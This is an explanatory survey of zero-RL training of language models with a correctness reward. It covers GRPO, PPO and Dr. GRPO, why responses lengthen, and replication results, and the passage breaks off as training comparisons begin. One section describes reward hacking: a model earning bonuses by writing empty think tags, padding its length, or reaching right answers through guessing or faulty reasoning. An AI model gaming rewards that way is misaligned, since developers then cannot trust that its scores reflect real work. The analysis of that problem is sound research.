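# Length growth and output format in reasoning models trained with a correctness reward alone

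## Reinforcement learning from a base model with a correctness reward

Zero reinforcement learning, or zero RL, trains a language model to reason, starting from a base model, which has been pretrained but has had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at problems with known answers, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the only reward is a correctness reward, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Any added reward term, such as one for layout or length, is an auxiliary reward.

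The method drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reported that the model's answers improved steadily over thousands of training steps and grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though no reward term favored length. Other groups then tried to reproduce the run, some without a reward for format. Many still saw responses lengthen and settle into a stable format, and researchers disagree about why.

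### How a base model produces a response

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, was trained this way on 14.8 trillion tokens. It had already seen a great deal of mathematics and code before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek's researchers also noticed that some of the web pages in the corpus contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

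To generate a response, a program feeds the model a question, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Generation stops when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text, or when the response reaches a token limit set by the researchers. Researchers directly set only the maximum length. Below that limit, length depends on the probability of the end-of-sequence token at each position, so training that shifts the model's token probabilities will shift the length too. A response that reaches the limit before stating its answer normally receives no reward. The truncation rate is the share of responses that the limit cuts off.

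A base model continues text, and a plausible continuation of an exam question may be another exam question. Researchers therefore wrap each question in a template, a fixed text that sets the context and often describes the desired output format. How much a template matters depends on the model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition problems and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with DeepSeek's template than without one. Qwen2.5 models, which most replications start from, tried to answer every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions joined to their answers, in which case these are base models only in a loose sense.

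### One training step

At the start of each step, the program samples several responses, called a group, from the current model for each question in a batch. In a companion run on the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each, for a total of 512. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 128 questions and 64 responses to each, for a total of 8,192.

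Grading a long response requires answer extraction, a rule for finding the final answer in the text. For mathematics, DeepSeek asked for the answer in a specified form, such as a box. Hu and colleagues' grader compares the text between a pair of answer tags with the reference answer. Under a strict rule like that, a correct answer in the wrong place scores 0, so the grader can favor some layouts even without a format reward.

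The program then turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a response did than expected, and in the simplest methods the expected reward is the average of the response's group. If 4 of 16 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A method that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation then gives each right response an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 were right, its advantage would be about +3.87.

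The final step updates the model, raising the probability of each token, given the text before it, in responses with a positive advantage and lowering it in responses with a negative advantage. In the simplest methods, every token in a response has the same advantage, so a decisive step and a pointless digression in the same correct solution get equal credit. The difference between them can show up only over many samples.

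*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when the responses in a group are all correct or all incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The base model therefore has to be able to solve some of the problems before training starts. Liu and colleagues checked this by sampling eight responses per question, and all the base models they tried produced enough correct answers to learn from the reward.

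### The policy gradient, PPO and GRPO

The mathematics behind the update is short. Write $q$ for a question, $o$ for a response, $|o|$ for its number of tokens, $o_t$ for its $t$-th token and $o_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to next tokens, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. $R(q,o)$ is the reward. Training aims to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$, and its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, is

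$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\,\bigl(R(q,o)-B\bigr)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled responses. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ points in the direction that makes token $o_t$ more likely. The bracket is the advantage. Its sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely, and its magnitude scales the update. $B$ is a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. Subtracting it reduces noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided $B$ does not depend on $o_t$, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero.

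Sampling long responses is expensive, and researchers would like to take several update steps on each batch. With the plain gradient this often wrecks the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, is the usual remedy. For language models its objective reads

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\min\Bigl(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\Bigr)\right].$$

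The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of token $o_t$ under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, the policy that generated the samples, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage at token $t$. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. At that value, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective, nor does lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage by more than 20%. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty.

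PPO usually gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. In Hu and colleagues' settings, the advantage at a token equals the final reward minus the value model's prediction there, so different tokens in one response can have different advantages. The value model takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes this training even harder, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

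Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the value model and uses the group average as the baseline. In its original form, from DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],$$

$$S_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Bigl\{\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\bigr)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

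$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

$G$ is the size of the group, $o_i$ is its $i$-th response, $S_i$ is that response's share of the objective, $R_i$ is its reward, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio at its $t$-th token. The advantage $\hat A_i$ is the same for every token in a response. Because the advantage is computed only by comparing responses within the group, GRPO runs tend to sample many responses per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

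The last term is the KL penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. GRPO puts this penalty in the loss. PPO, as commonly used for language models, instead subtracts it from the reward at each token, so it adds up over the response. DeepSeek's researchers suspect that this indirectly discourages long answers. Several later runs, including Hu and colleagues', leave the penalty out.

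The $1/|o_i|$ factor in GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which is per-response averaging, and Liu and colleagues attribute part of the observed length growth to it. The factor dates from a different setting, as the *DeepSeekMath* run started from an instruction-tuned model, used a learned reward model and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Some published versions of PPO include such a factor and others do not. *DeepSeek-R1* writes GRPO with one probability ratio for the whole response and no division by length, so its formula alone does not show which averaging the R1-Zero run used.

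### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual first stage in which a model imitates worked examples. They argued that human-written solutions often leave out explicit reflection and checking, and that imitating them could hold the model back. The training problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, all with answers that a program could check.

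The reward had two parts of equal weight. An accuracy reward checked the final answer, or ran the code against test cases. A format reward checked that the model put its reasoning between think tags. R1-Zero was therefore trained on format as well as correctness, with no separate reward for length. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models, networks trained to score responses, because a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes over a long training run.

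The template only described a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about the problem and then gives the answer, each inside its own pair of tags. DeepSeek's researchers left out any request to reflect or to use a particular strategy so that they could see what the model did on its own.

Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the first version of the paper, or to 77.9% according to a later version. Average response length on the training problems also rose during the run. DeepSeek's researchers interpreted this increase as the model learning to spend more "thinking time" on hard problems, and called it "not the result of external adjustments but rather an intrinsic development". They cited behaviour that appeared during training, such as going back over earlier steps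 and trying another approach. In one much-quoted response, an intermediate version of the model broke off, announced an "aha moment" and started the derivation again.

The later version of the paper complicates this reading. DeepSeek raised the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536 at about step 8,200, and length and accuracy both jumped at that point, so at least that part of the curve followed an external adjustment. The same version reports that the count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold over training, though longer responses alone would explain some of the rise. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000, close to when the limit changed. None of this refutes DeepSeek's interpretation, since a model that reasons at greater length because it helps would also use the extra room. But a model that merely writes more could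 produce the same curve.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages. For the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a first stage of training on readable examples. *Nature* published the work in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quoted a researcher who called the model "quite influential" in the field. The replications, however, set out to reproduce R1-Zero.

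### Two changes without a reward

A correctness reward gives a right answer the same score whether the response is three lines or thirty pages, and whether the reasoning is in numbered steps or a single paragraph, as long as the grader can find the result. Yet length changed in R1-Zero and again when other groups repeated the experiment. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports gains in both accuracy and response length across a diverse range of base models. Layout changed too, including in runs such as Open-Reasoner-Zero that had no format reward.

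Hu and colleagues argue that a correctness reward is enough to produce longer responses and a stable format, which develop as the model learns to solve the problems using plain PPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth is an artefact of the loss function, which penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter model. They found that a naive version produced redundant and poorly readable reasoning, and concluded that length and readability still need deliberate control.

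## The view that a correctness reward is enough

On this view, zero RL needs no reward for length or layout, because training will reinforce whatever length and layout help the model answer correctly. Hu and colleagues argue this most directly. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which used a different algorithm and a wider range of models, provides much of the supporting evidence.

A reward that doesn't depend on length can still change it. Suppose a model writes 64 responses to a problem, and half of them are longer because they include a check of the result. If 16 of the 32 longer responses are right and only 8 of the 32 shorter ones are, the average reward is 0.375. With that average as the baseline, each right response has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The longer responses then average +0.125 and the shorter ones −0.125, so the update makes checking, and therefore longer responses, more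 likely. If checking had made responses less accurate, the update would have favored shorter ones.

The weaker version of this view is that responses can lengthen without an auxiliary reward. One training run in which they lengthened under a correctness reward alone would establish this. The stronger version is that the correctness reward causes the lengthening, which is much harder to show because researchers have to rule out other causes.

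### Removing other influences on length

Hu and colleagues removed many of the other influences. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems from competition mathematics and synthetic reasoning tasks. They left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their grader could not check reliably, and dropped problems with a zero or very high pass rate.

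Each training step updates the policy only once. The policy hasn't changed since it generated the responses, so every probability ratio equals 1 and PPO's clipping has no effect. The update is therefore close to the plain policy gradient with a value model as the baseline.

PPO has two settings that can affect length even when the reward does not. Both belong to generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the formula that combines the final reward with the value model's predictions to give each token an advantage:

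$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k).$$

The response has $T$ tokens, numbered from 0, and $s_k$ is the text before token $k$. $V(s_k)$ is the value model's prediction from that text, and it is zero once the response has ended. $r_k$ is the reward at token $k$, which is zero until the last token. Each $\delta_k$ measures how much the expected reward changed when the model wrote token $k$. Hu and colleagues set both the discount factor $\gamma$ and the parameter $\lambda$ to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel, leaving only the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, however far token $t$ is from the end of the response.

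A discount factor below 1 would act as an implicit length penalty. At $\gamma=0.999$, discounting multiplies the reward for a correct answer by about 0.37 if the answer is 1,000 tokens away, and by less than 0.01 if it is 5,000 tokens away. Hu and colleagues report that values below 1 shortened responses and limited final performance.

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the final reward directly affects earlier tokens. At $\lambda=0.95$, the reward's direct weight on a token 100 positions before the end is about 0.006, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the value model's estimates. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the training reward rose quickly and settled near 0.8 with $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=0.95$, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length was unstable.

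They also tried the KL penalty in the loss and in the reward. The run without a KL penalty had the best average accuracy and the most growth in length, which fits the DeepSeek researchers' suspicion about it. The template still gave the model some encouragement to write at length from the start, because it describes an assistant that reasons before it answers.

*SimpleRL-Zoo*, by contrast, used GRPO with a small KL penalty to train ten base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with nearly the same settings for each. Each model trained on only about 8,000 problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty). Weaker models got easier problems and simpler templates. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one 0. Because the two projects differ in so many respects, their agreement is stronger evidence than a second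 run of the same recipe would be.

### How length changed

Average reward and average response length both rose during training in all four of Hu and colleagues' models. The 32B model's length fluctuated, but its reward kept rising. In the 7B run, reward and length both began to climb faster at around step 680, as did the length of correct responses containing words such as "wait" and "recheck". Hu and colleagues call such jumps "step moments" and interpret them as emerging reasoning ability, though they say the mechanism needs further study. The timing suggests that longer reasoning had started to increase reward, but some other change could have raised both.

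Hu and colleagues compared training on the 7,500 training problems of MATH with training on larger sets, which had up to 30,000 problems according to their text and 57,000 according to a figure caption. The larger sets gave higher rewards and longer responses, while training on MATH alone soon reached a plateau. They connect this to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that scale with data and computation tend to beat clever design. They think the effort others put into reward design should go into more problems and more training.

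The *SimpleRL-Zoo* results show that responses can grow longer with little training. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from about 300 tokens per response to more than 1,200 in 80 training iterations on roughly 8,000 easy problems. Average length rose in nine of the paper's ten models.

Mistral-7B is a doubtful case among those nine, so the growth looks healthy in at most eight models. Besides overall length, the researchers tracked the truncation rate and the average length of responses that ended on their own. For most models, the truncation rate stayed below 5% while the length of finished responses increased. Mistral-7B had a high truncation rate, and when the researchers read its long responses, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

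Response length also rose sharply when training became unstable. When Mistral-Small-24B was trained with groups of one or four responses per question, its responses kept getting longer but no more accurate. With groups of 32, length was steadier, and accuracy after 100 steps was about 6 points higher than with groups of 8. The reward was the same in every case, so longer responses are weak evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy also rises.

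Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialized for mathematics, was the model whose finished responses stayed about the same length under both PPO and GRPO. Its average response length changed mainly with the truncation rate. The researchers suggest two reasons: the model can handle only about 4,000 tokens of context, and it was already good at MATH, so the training problems may not have required longer solutions. They did not test either explanation by extending the context or using harder problems.

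### How accuracy changed

Accuracy rose in all ten models. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for eight of them.

| Base model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | Rose, with many truncated responses |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | Rose |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | Rose |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | Rose |
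| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | Rose |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | Rose |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | No sustained rise |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | Rose |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the largest accuracy gain of the ten models, 22.3 points, and was the only one whose responses did not get longer. A correctness reward can therefore improve accuracy greatly without making responses longer. This is compatible with the view, which predicts longer responses only where length helps. But it also means that the accuracy gains in the other nine models are not enough to show that the extra length caused them.

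For the weakest models, most of the improvement came on easy problems. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K but stayed at 0.2% on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

Hu and colleagues compared their 32B model with DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained from the same base model. Their model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's. It scored 92.2% against 91.6% on MATH500 (500 held-out MATH problems), and 55.5% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 1.1-point lead is about a third of a problem. With margins this small, it is safer to say that the simpler reward matched DeepSeek's result than that it beat it.

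Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each of their steps used 16 times as many responses (8,192 against 512), so their run used about 1.6 times as many responses in total. Their run ended with a stage of 100 steps on about 13,000 hard problems, each of which the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. Because the two runs also differed in algorithm and data, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the simpler reward.

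Model size made a much larger difference than any of these margins. With the same recipe, the three smaller models, at 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B, scored 1.0%, 3.5% and 17.9% on AIME 2024 and 31.0%, 58.0% and 81.4% on MATH500. So a correctness reward is enough to improve a small model, but far from enough to make it strong.

Both groups also report gains outside mathematics, but their scores for the untrained model conflict. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that Qwen2.5-32B rose from 62.7% to 82.5% after training on 8,000 mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues report 83.3% for the same untrained model and 84.9% for their trained version. The base model evidently already had the knowledge. Its lower starting score in *SimpleRL-Zoo* probably reflects the prompting and grading used there, in which case most of the 20-point gain came from learning to answer in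 a form the grader could read.

Some of the gains in mathematics may have the same source, but a further result suggests that it does not explain all of them. Researchers gave the models several attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. After training, Mistral-Small-24B solved more problems in one attempt than the base model had solved in eight. It kept a lead of 13 to 30 points on two competition benchmarks as the researchers raised the number of attempts to 128. Repeated attempts give a base model more chances to produce a readable answer, so a problem with layout alone should have mattered less as the number of attempts grew.

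### The case against extra reward terms

Hu and colleagues argue that adding an auxiliary reward to a correctness reward is more likely to do harm than to make training faster or tidier, because it encourages reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. A model can earn a bonus for think tags by writing the tags around nothing useful, and a bonus for length by padding. A correctness reward leaves fewer shortcuts because only a right answer earns it.

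Hu and colleagues go further and claim that a minimal reward leaves no room for hacking. This is too strong, because a model can still earn full reward by guessing correctly or by reaching the right number through faulty reasoning. A more defensible claim is that each added reward term creates more ways to score well without solving the problem. Hu and colleagues give little evidence even for this, since they mention only preliminary experiments with complicated rewards and report no figures.

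*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides a measured comparison using two 1.5B models trained with GRPO, a binary correctness reward and no length term. The average reward started at about −0.6, so a wrong answer must have scored −1 rather than 0, but GRPO's normalization cancels that difference. Both models had already learned from the written reasoning of stronger models, so these are not zero RL runs and bear on the view only indirectly.

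He and colleagues then repeated one of the runs with a penalty on responses that came within 4,000 tokens of the limit. Accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off at about 50%, compared with 55% without the penalty. The entropy of the model's token choices, a measure of how varied they are, fell from 1.2–1.4 to 0.5–0.6. They conclude that the penalty pushed the model toward short answers before it had explored what worked. They add that a similar penalty had helped in an earlier project, DAPO, so the harm may depend on the rest of the training setup.

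In the run without a penalty, average response length fell from 7,000–8,000 tokens at the start to 4,000–5,000 by step 1,000, and stayed there. This supports the view in one respect, because a correctness reward and a token limit were enough to cut the excess. It also shows that the reward does not inherently favor longer text, so the lengthening of responses in zero RL must depend partly on the model's starting point.

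The choice of grader also matters, so two rewards that depend only on correctness can evidently have different effects. When He and colleagues kept the penalty but switched to a more lenient checker, which accepts more correct answers in unusual notation, accuracy leveled off even lower, at about 45%. They suspect that strict grading had forced the model to be precise, but they did not test this.

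*SimpleRL-Zoo* adds two related observations. Penalizing the model for breaking the required format lowered accuracy, and so did fine-tuning it on examples before reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general instruction data for varying lengths of time and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The best average accuracy was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 48.2% after 10 steps, 38.9% after 200 and 34.0% after 4,000. Fine-tuning on short worked solutions to mathematics problems gave the model a better start but lowered the maximum accuracy and response length it reached. The researchers attribute this to lost exploration. A model that has learned to imitate one style of answer tries fewer alternatives, and a correctness reward can only reinforce what the model tries.

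### Later runs with the same reward

A plain correctness reward has since become a standard experimental setting. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a study of optimization methods, applies one to Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B. Its grader checks only the last 300 characters of a response for the answer, and a truncated response can still score 1 if the right answer is there. This usually works like any other correctness reward, but it favors responses that end soon after the answer. Tang and colleagues included a format reward in their trillion-parameter run, so it does not test the view in its pure form.

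*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of its open models, describes the most informative later runs. The researchers applied zero RL to their own base model. For mathematics, they used 13,300 problems and a reward of 1 or 0, with no KL penalty. The mathematics run is the relevant one here because the general chat runs used a language model as the judge. Accuracy on AIME rose sharply in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that.

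The Olmo researchers know what their base model was trained on, whereas only Alibaba knows this for Qwen. They removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining data, then checked for any remaining overlap by training with random rewards. In some earlier work with other models, random rewards had produced large gains, apparently by bringing out memorized answers. In the Olmo runs, benchmark scores stayed flat or fell under random rewards, so the accuracy gains from the correctness reward did depend on rewarding correctness. The researchers report only the control's effect on scores, so it doesn't show whether length growth also depends on rewarding correctness.

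They also compared two early versions of the base model that differed in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. Under the same kind of training, one version's responses grew longer and the other's did not. The researchers attribute the difference to the second version having seen too little reasoning data, and say it did not learn to backtrack or check its answers. This seriously qualifies the view. Hu and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5 models in their main runs, and those models can already reason in steps and correct themselves before any reinforcement learning. Effects that seem to come from the reward may depend on habits learned in pretraining.

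Responses often grow longer under a correctness reward, but not always. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports another case without growth. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 466 tokens per response on MATH500 before training. After reinforcement learning, with either an answer checker or a learned reward model, every version averaged between 433 and 557.

### The untested rival explanation

These runs support the weaker version of the view. Responses lengthened in several model families without any reward for length, and accuracy usually rose as well. The stronger version, that the reward causes the growth, would need a comparison of different ways to average the loss over tokens, which neither of the two main replications made. Hu and colleagues varied the GAE settings, the KL penalty and the amount of data. *SimpleRL-Zoo* varied the base model, problem difficulty and group size, but used per-token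 averaging in all its runs. Hu and colleagues write their objective as an average over tokens but don't specify how the program computes it for responses of different lengths.

That does not test Liu and colleagues' explanation, which is specifically about wrong answers. Hu and colleagues plot the length of correct responses that contain reflective words, which grows, but they don't plot the same curve for wrong answers, where an effect of the loss should be easiest to see.

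## The view that the loss function inflates length

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth in length comes from how training programs average the loss. GRPO as published contains two divisions that don't follow from the goal of maximizing reward. One of them, the division by response length, pushes the model toward longer wrong answers. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions.

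Liu and colleagues accept that zero RL improves accuracy and that length can rise along with it. They object to treating a rising length curve as a sign of better reasoning, because the loss function could produce part of the rise.

### Deriving the gradient

Take a single question $q$. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward, which sums over every possible response $o$ its probability times its reward:

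$$J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(q,o).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(q,o)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(q,o)\bigr].$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the response length $|o|$ appears only as the upper end of that sum. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the group, $\bar R$, as its baseline. With $G$ sampled responses, the estimate is

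$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\,(R_i-\bar R).$$

A baseline must not depend on the response it is applied to, but $\bar R$ includes that response's own reward. However, multiplying $R_i-\bar R$ by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly $R_i$ minus the mean reward of the other responses, and that mean is a valid baseline. The factor is the same for every response (8/7 in a group of eight), so it only changes the step size, and a slightly different learning rate would cancel it.

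GRPO's own gradient looks different. On the first update after sampling, every probability ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. Without the KL penalty, the gradient is then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{R_i-\bar R}{|o_i|\,\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}).$$

The only differences are the factor $1/|o_i|$ and the division by the standard deviation, neither of which comes from the derivation. Because of them, GRPO does not follow the gradient of average reward.

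### How dividing by length changes the update

Suppose a group has one right response of 200 tokens and three wrong ones of 200, 400 and 800 tokens. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. GRPO gives the right response an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, then divides each advantage by the length of its response. Constant division uses the differences from the mean reward, +0.75 and −0.25, and divides them by 3,000 whatever the response's length. The table shows the resulting weight on each token, omitting the common factor $1/G$.

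| Response | Length in tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, constant division |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 200 | +0.0087 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.0029 | −0.00008 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.0014 | −0.00008 |
| Wrong | 800 | −0.0007 | −0.00008 |

The relative weights of the wrong answers matter more than the overall size of the weights, which the learning rate can offset. Under GRPO, each token of the 800-token answer, including the end-of-sequence token, gets a quarter of the penalty on each token of the 200-token answer, although both answers are equally wrong. The update therefore lowers the probability of stopping at token 200 four times as strongly as the probability of stopping at token 800, so over many updates long wrong answers lose less probability than short ones.

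Constant division doesn't create a bias toward short answers, even though the 800-token answer now has four times as many tokens at the same weight. The log-probability of a long response has more terms, and the derivation counts each of them once. The response as a whole still has an advantage of −0.25, the same as the other wrong answers.

Dividing by length has the opposite effect among right answers. If the group had also contained a right answer of 800 tokens, each of its tokens would have been reinforced a quarter as strongly as each token in the 200-token one. GRPO therefore favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. Responses that hit the token limit without an answer score 0 and are as long as a response can be, so they get the weakest penalty per token.

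Advantages within a group sum to zero, so right and wrong answers start with equal total weight. Dividing by length then favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, so the net effect on average length depends on how the lengths are spread. Wrong answers probably vary more in length, because some run on until the limit, and that would favor growth. But this is a guess about typical runs that only experiments can check, and some later comparisons of averaging methods suggest the opposite.

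### How dividing by the standard deviation changes the update

With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of right answers. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are right, and it shrinks as a question becomes very easy or very hard. Dividing advantages by it therefore gives very easy and very hard questions more weight, which Liu and colleagues call a question-level difficulty bias. Normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but researchers usually compute the standard deviation over a whole batch, which rescales every question by the same amount.

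This bias can be larger in larger groups. With eight responses, the most lopsided group that still produces a gradient has one right answer or seven. Its standard deviation is about 0.33, so its advantages are multiplied by about 3.0, which is 1.5 times the multiplier of 2.0 for an evenly split group. With 64 responses, the most lopsided group has a standard deviation of about 0.12, and its multiplier is about four times that of an evenly split group.

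Often, all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, so the group produces no gradient. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set, and 27.1% in the other, had both right and wrong answers. So, at least with small groups, the questions that the standard deviation would distort most tend to produce no gradient.

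The difficulty bias has no direct effect on length, but it may interact with the length division. Most answers to a very hard question are wrong, and the larger multiplier increases the length division's effect on them.

### The change in code

A training program stores a batch as a table with one response per row, padded so that all rows are equally long. A mask marks which positions hold response tokens (1) and which hold the prompt or padding (0). GRPO programs typically take a masked mean, adding up the losses at the marked positions in a row and dividing by the number of marked positions. Constant division replaces that count with a fixed number:

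```python
# Per-response averaging (original GRPO)
row_loss = (token_loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / mask.sum(dim=1)

# Constant division (Dr. GRPO)
row_loss = (token_loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / MAX_TOKENS

loss = row_loss.mean()
```

Dr. GRPO also computes the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues suggest using the token limit as the constant and note that other constants also work and change only the size of the gradient.

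*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the difference with two responses, of 4 and 7 tokens, that have identical advantages. Under per-response averaging, each token's gradient is 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one. Constant division by 7 gives 0.14 for both, and per-token averaging gives 0.18 for both.

The textbook also warns about gradient accumulation, where a program splits a batch into smaller pieces to save memory and adds up their gradients. Per-token averaging then divides by the number of tokens in each piece, unless the program has counted the tokens in the whole batch beforehand. If each piece holds a single response, per-token averaging becomes per-response averaging. Constant division avoids this problem because its divisor doesn't depend on which responses share a piece.

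In Liu and colleagues' code repository, *understand r1 zero*, one command-line option switches between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The sample command draws 8 responses per question, with a limit of 3,000 tokens and no KL penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists Dr. GRPO as a loss type for its widely used training library.

### Training with and without the two divisions

Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with both algorithms on questions from MATH, using DeepSeek's template and a 0/1 correctness reward. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks during training.

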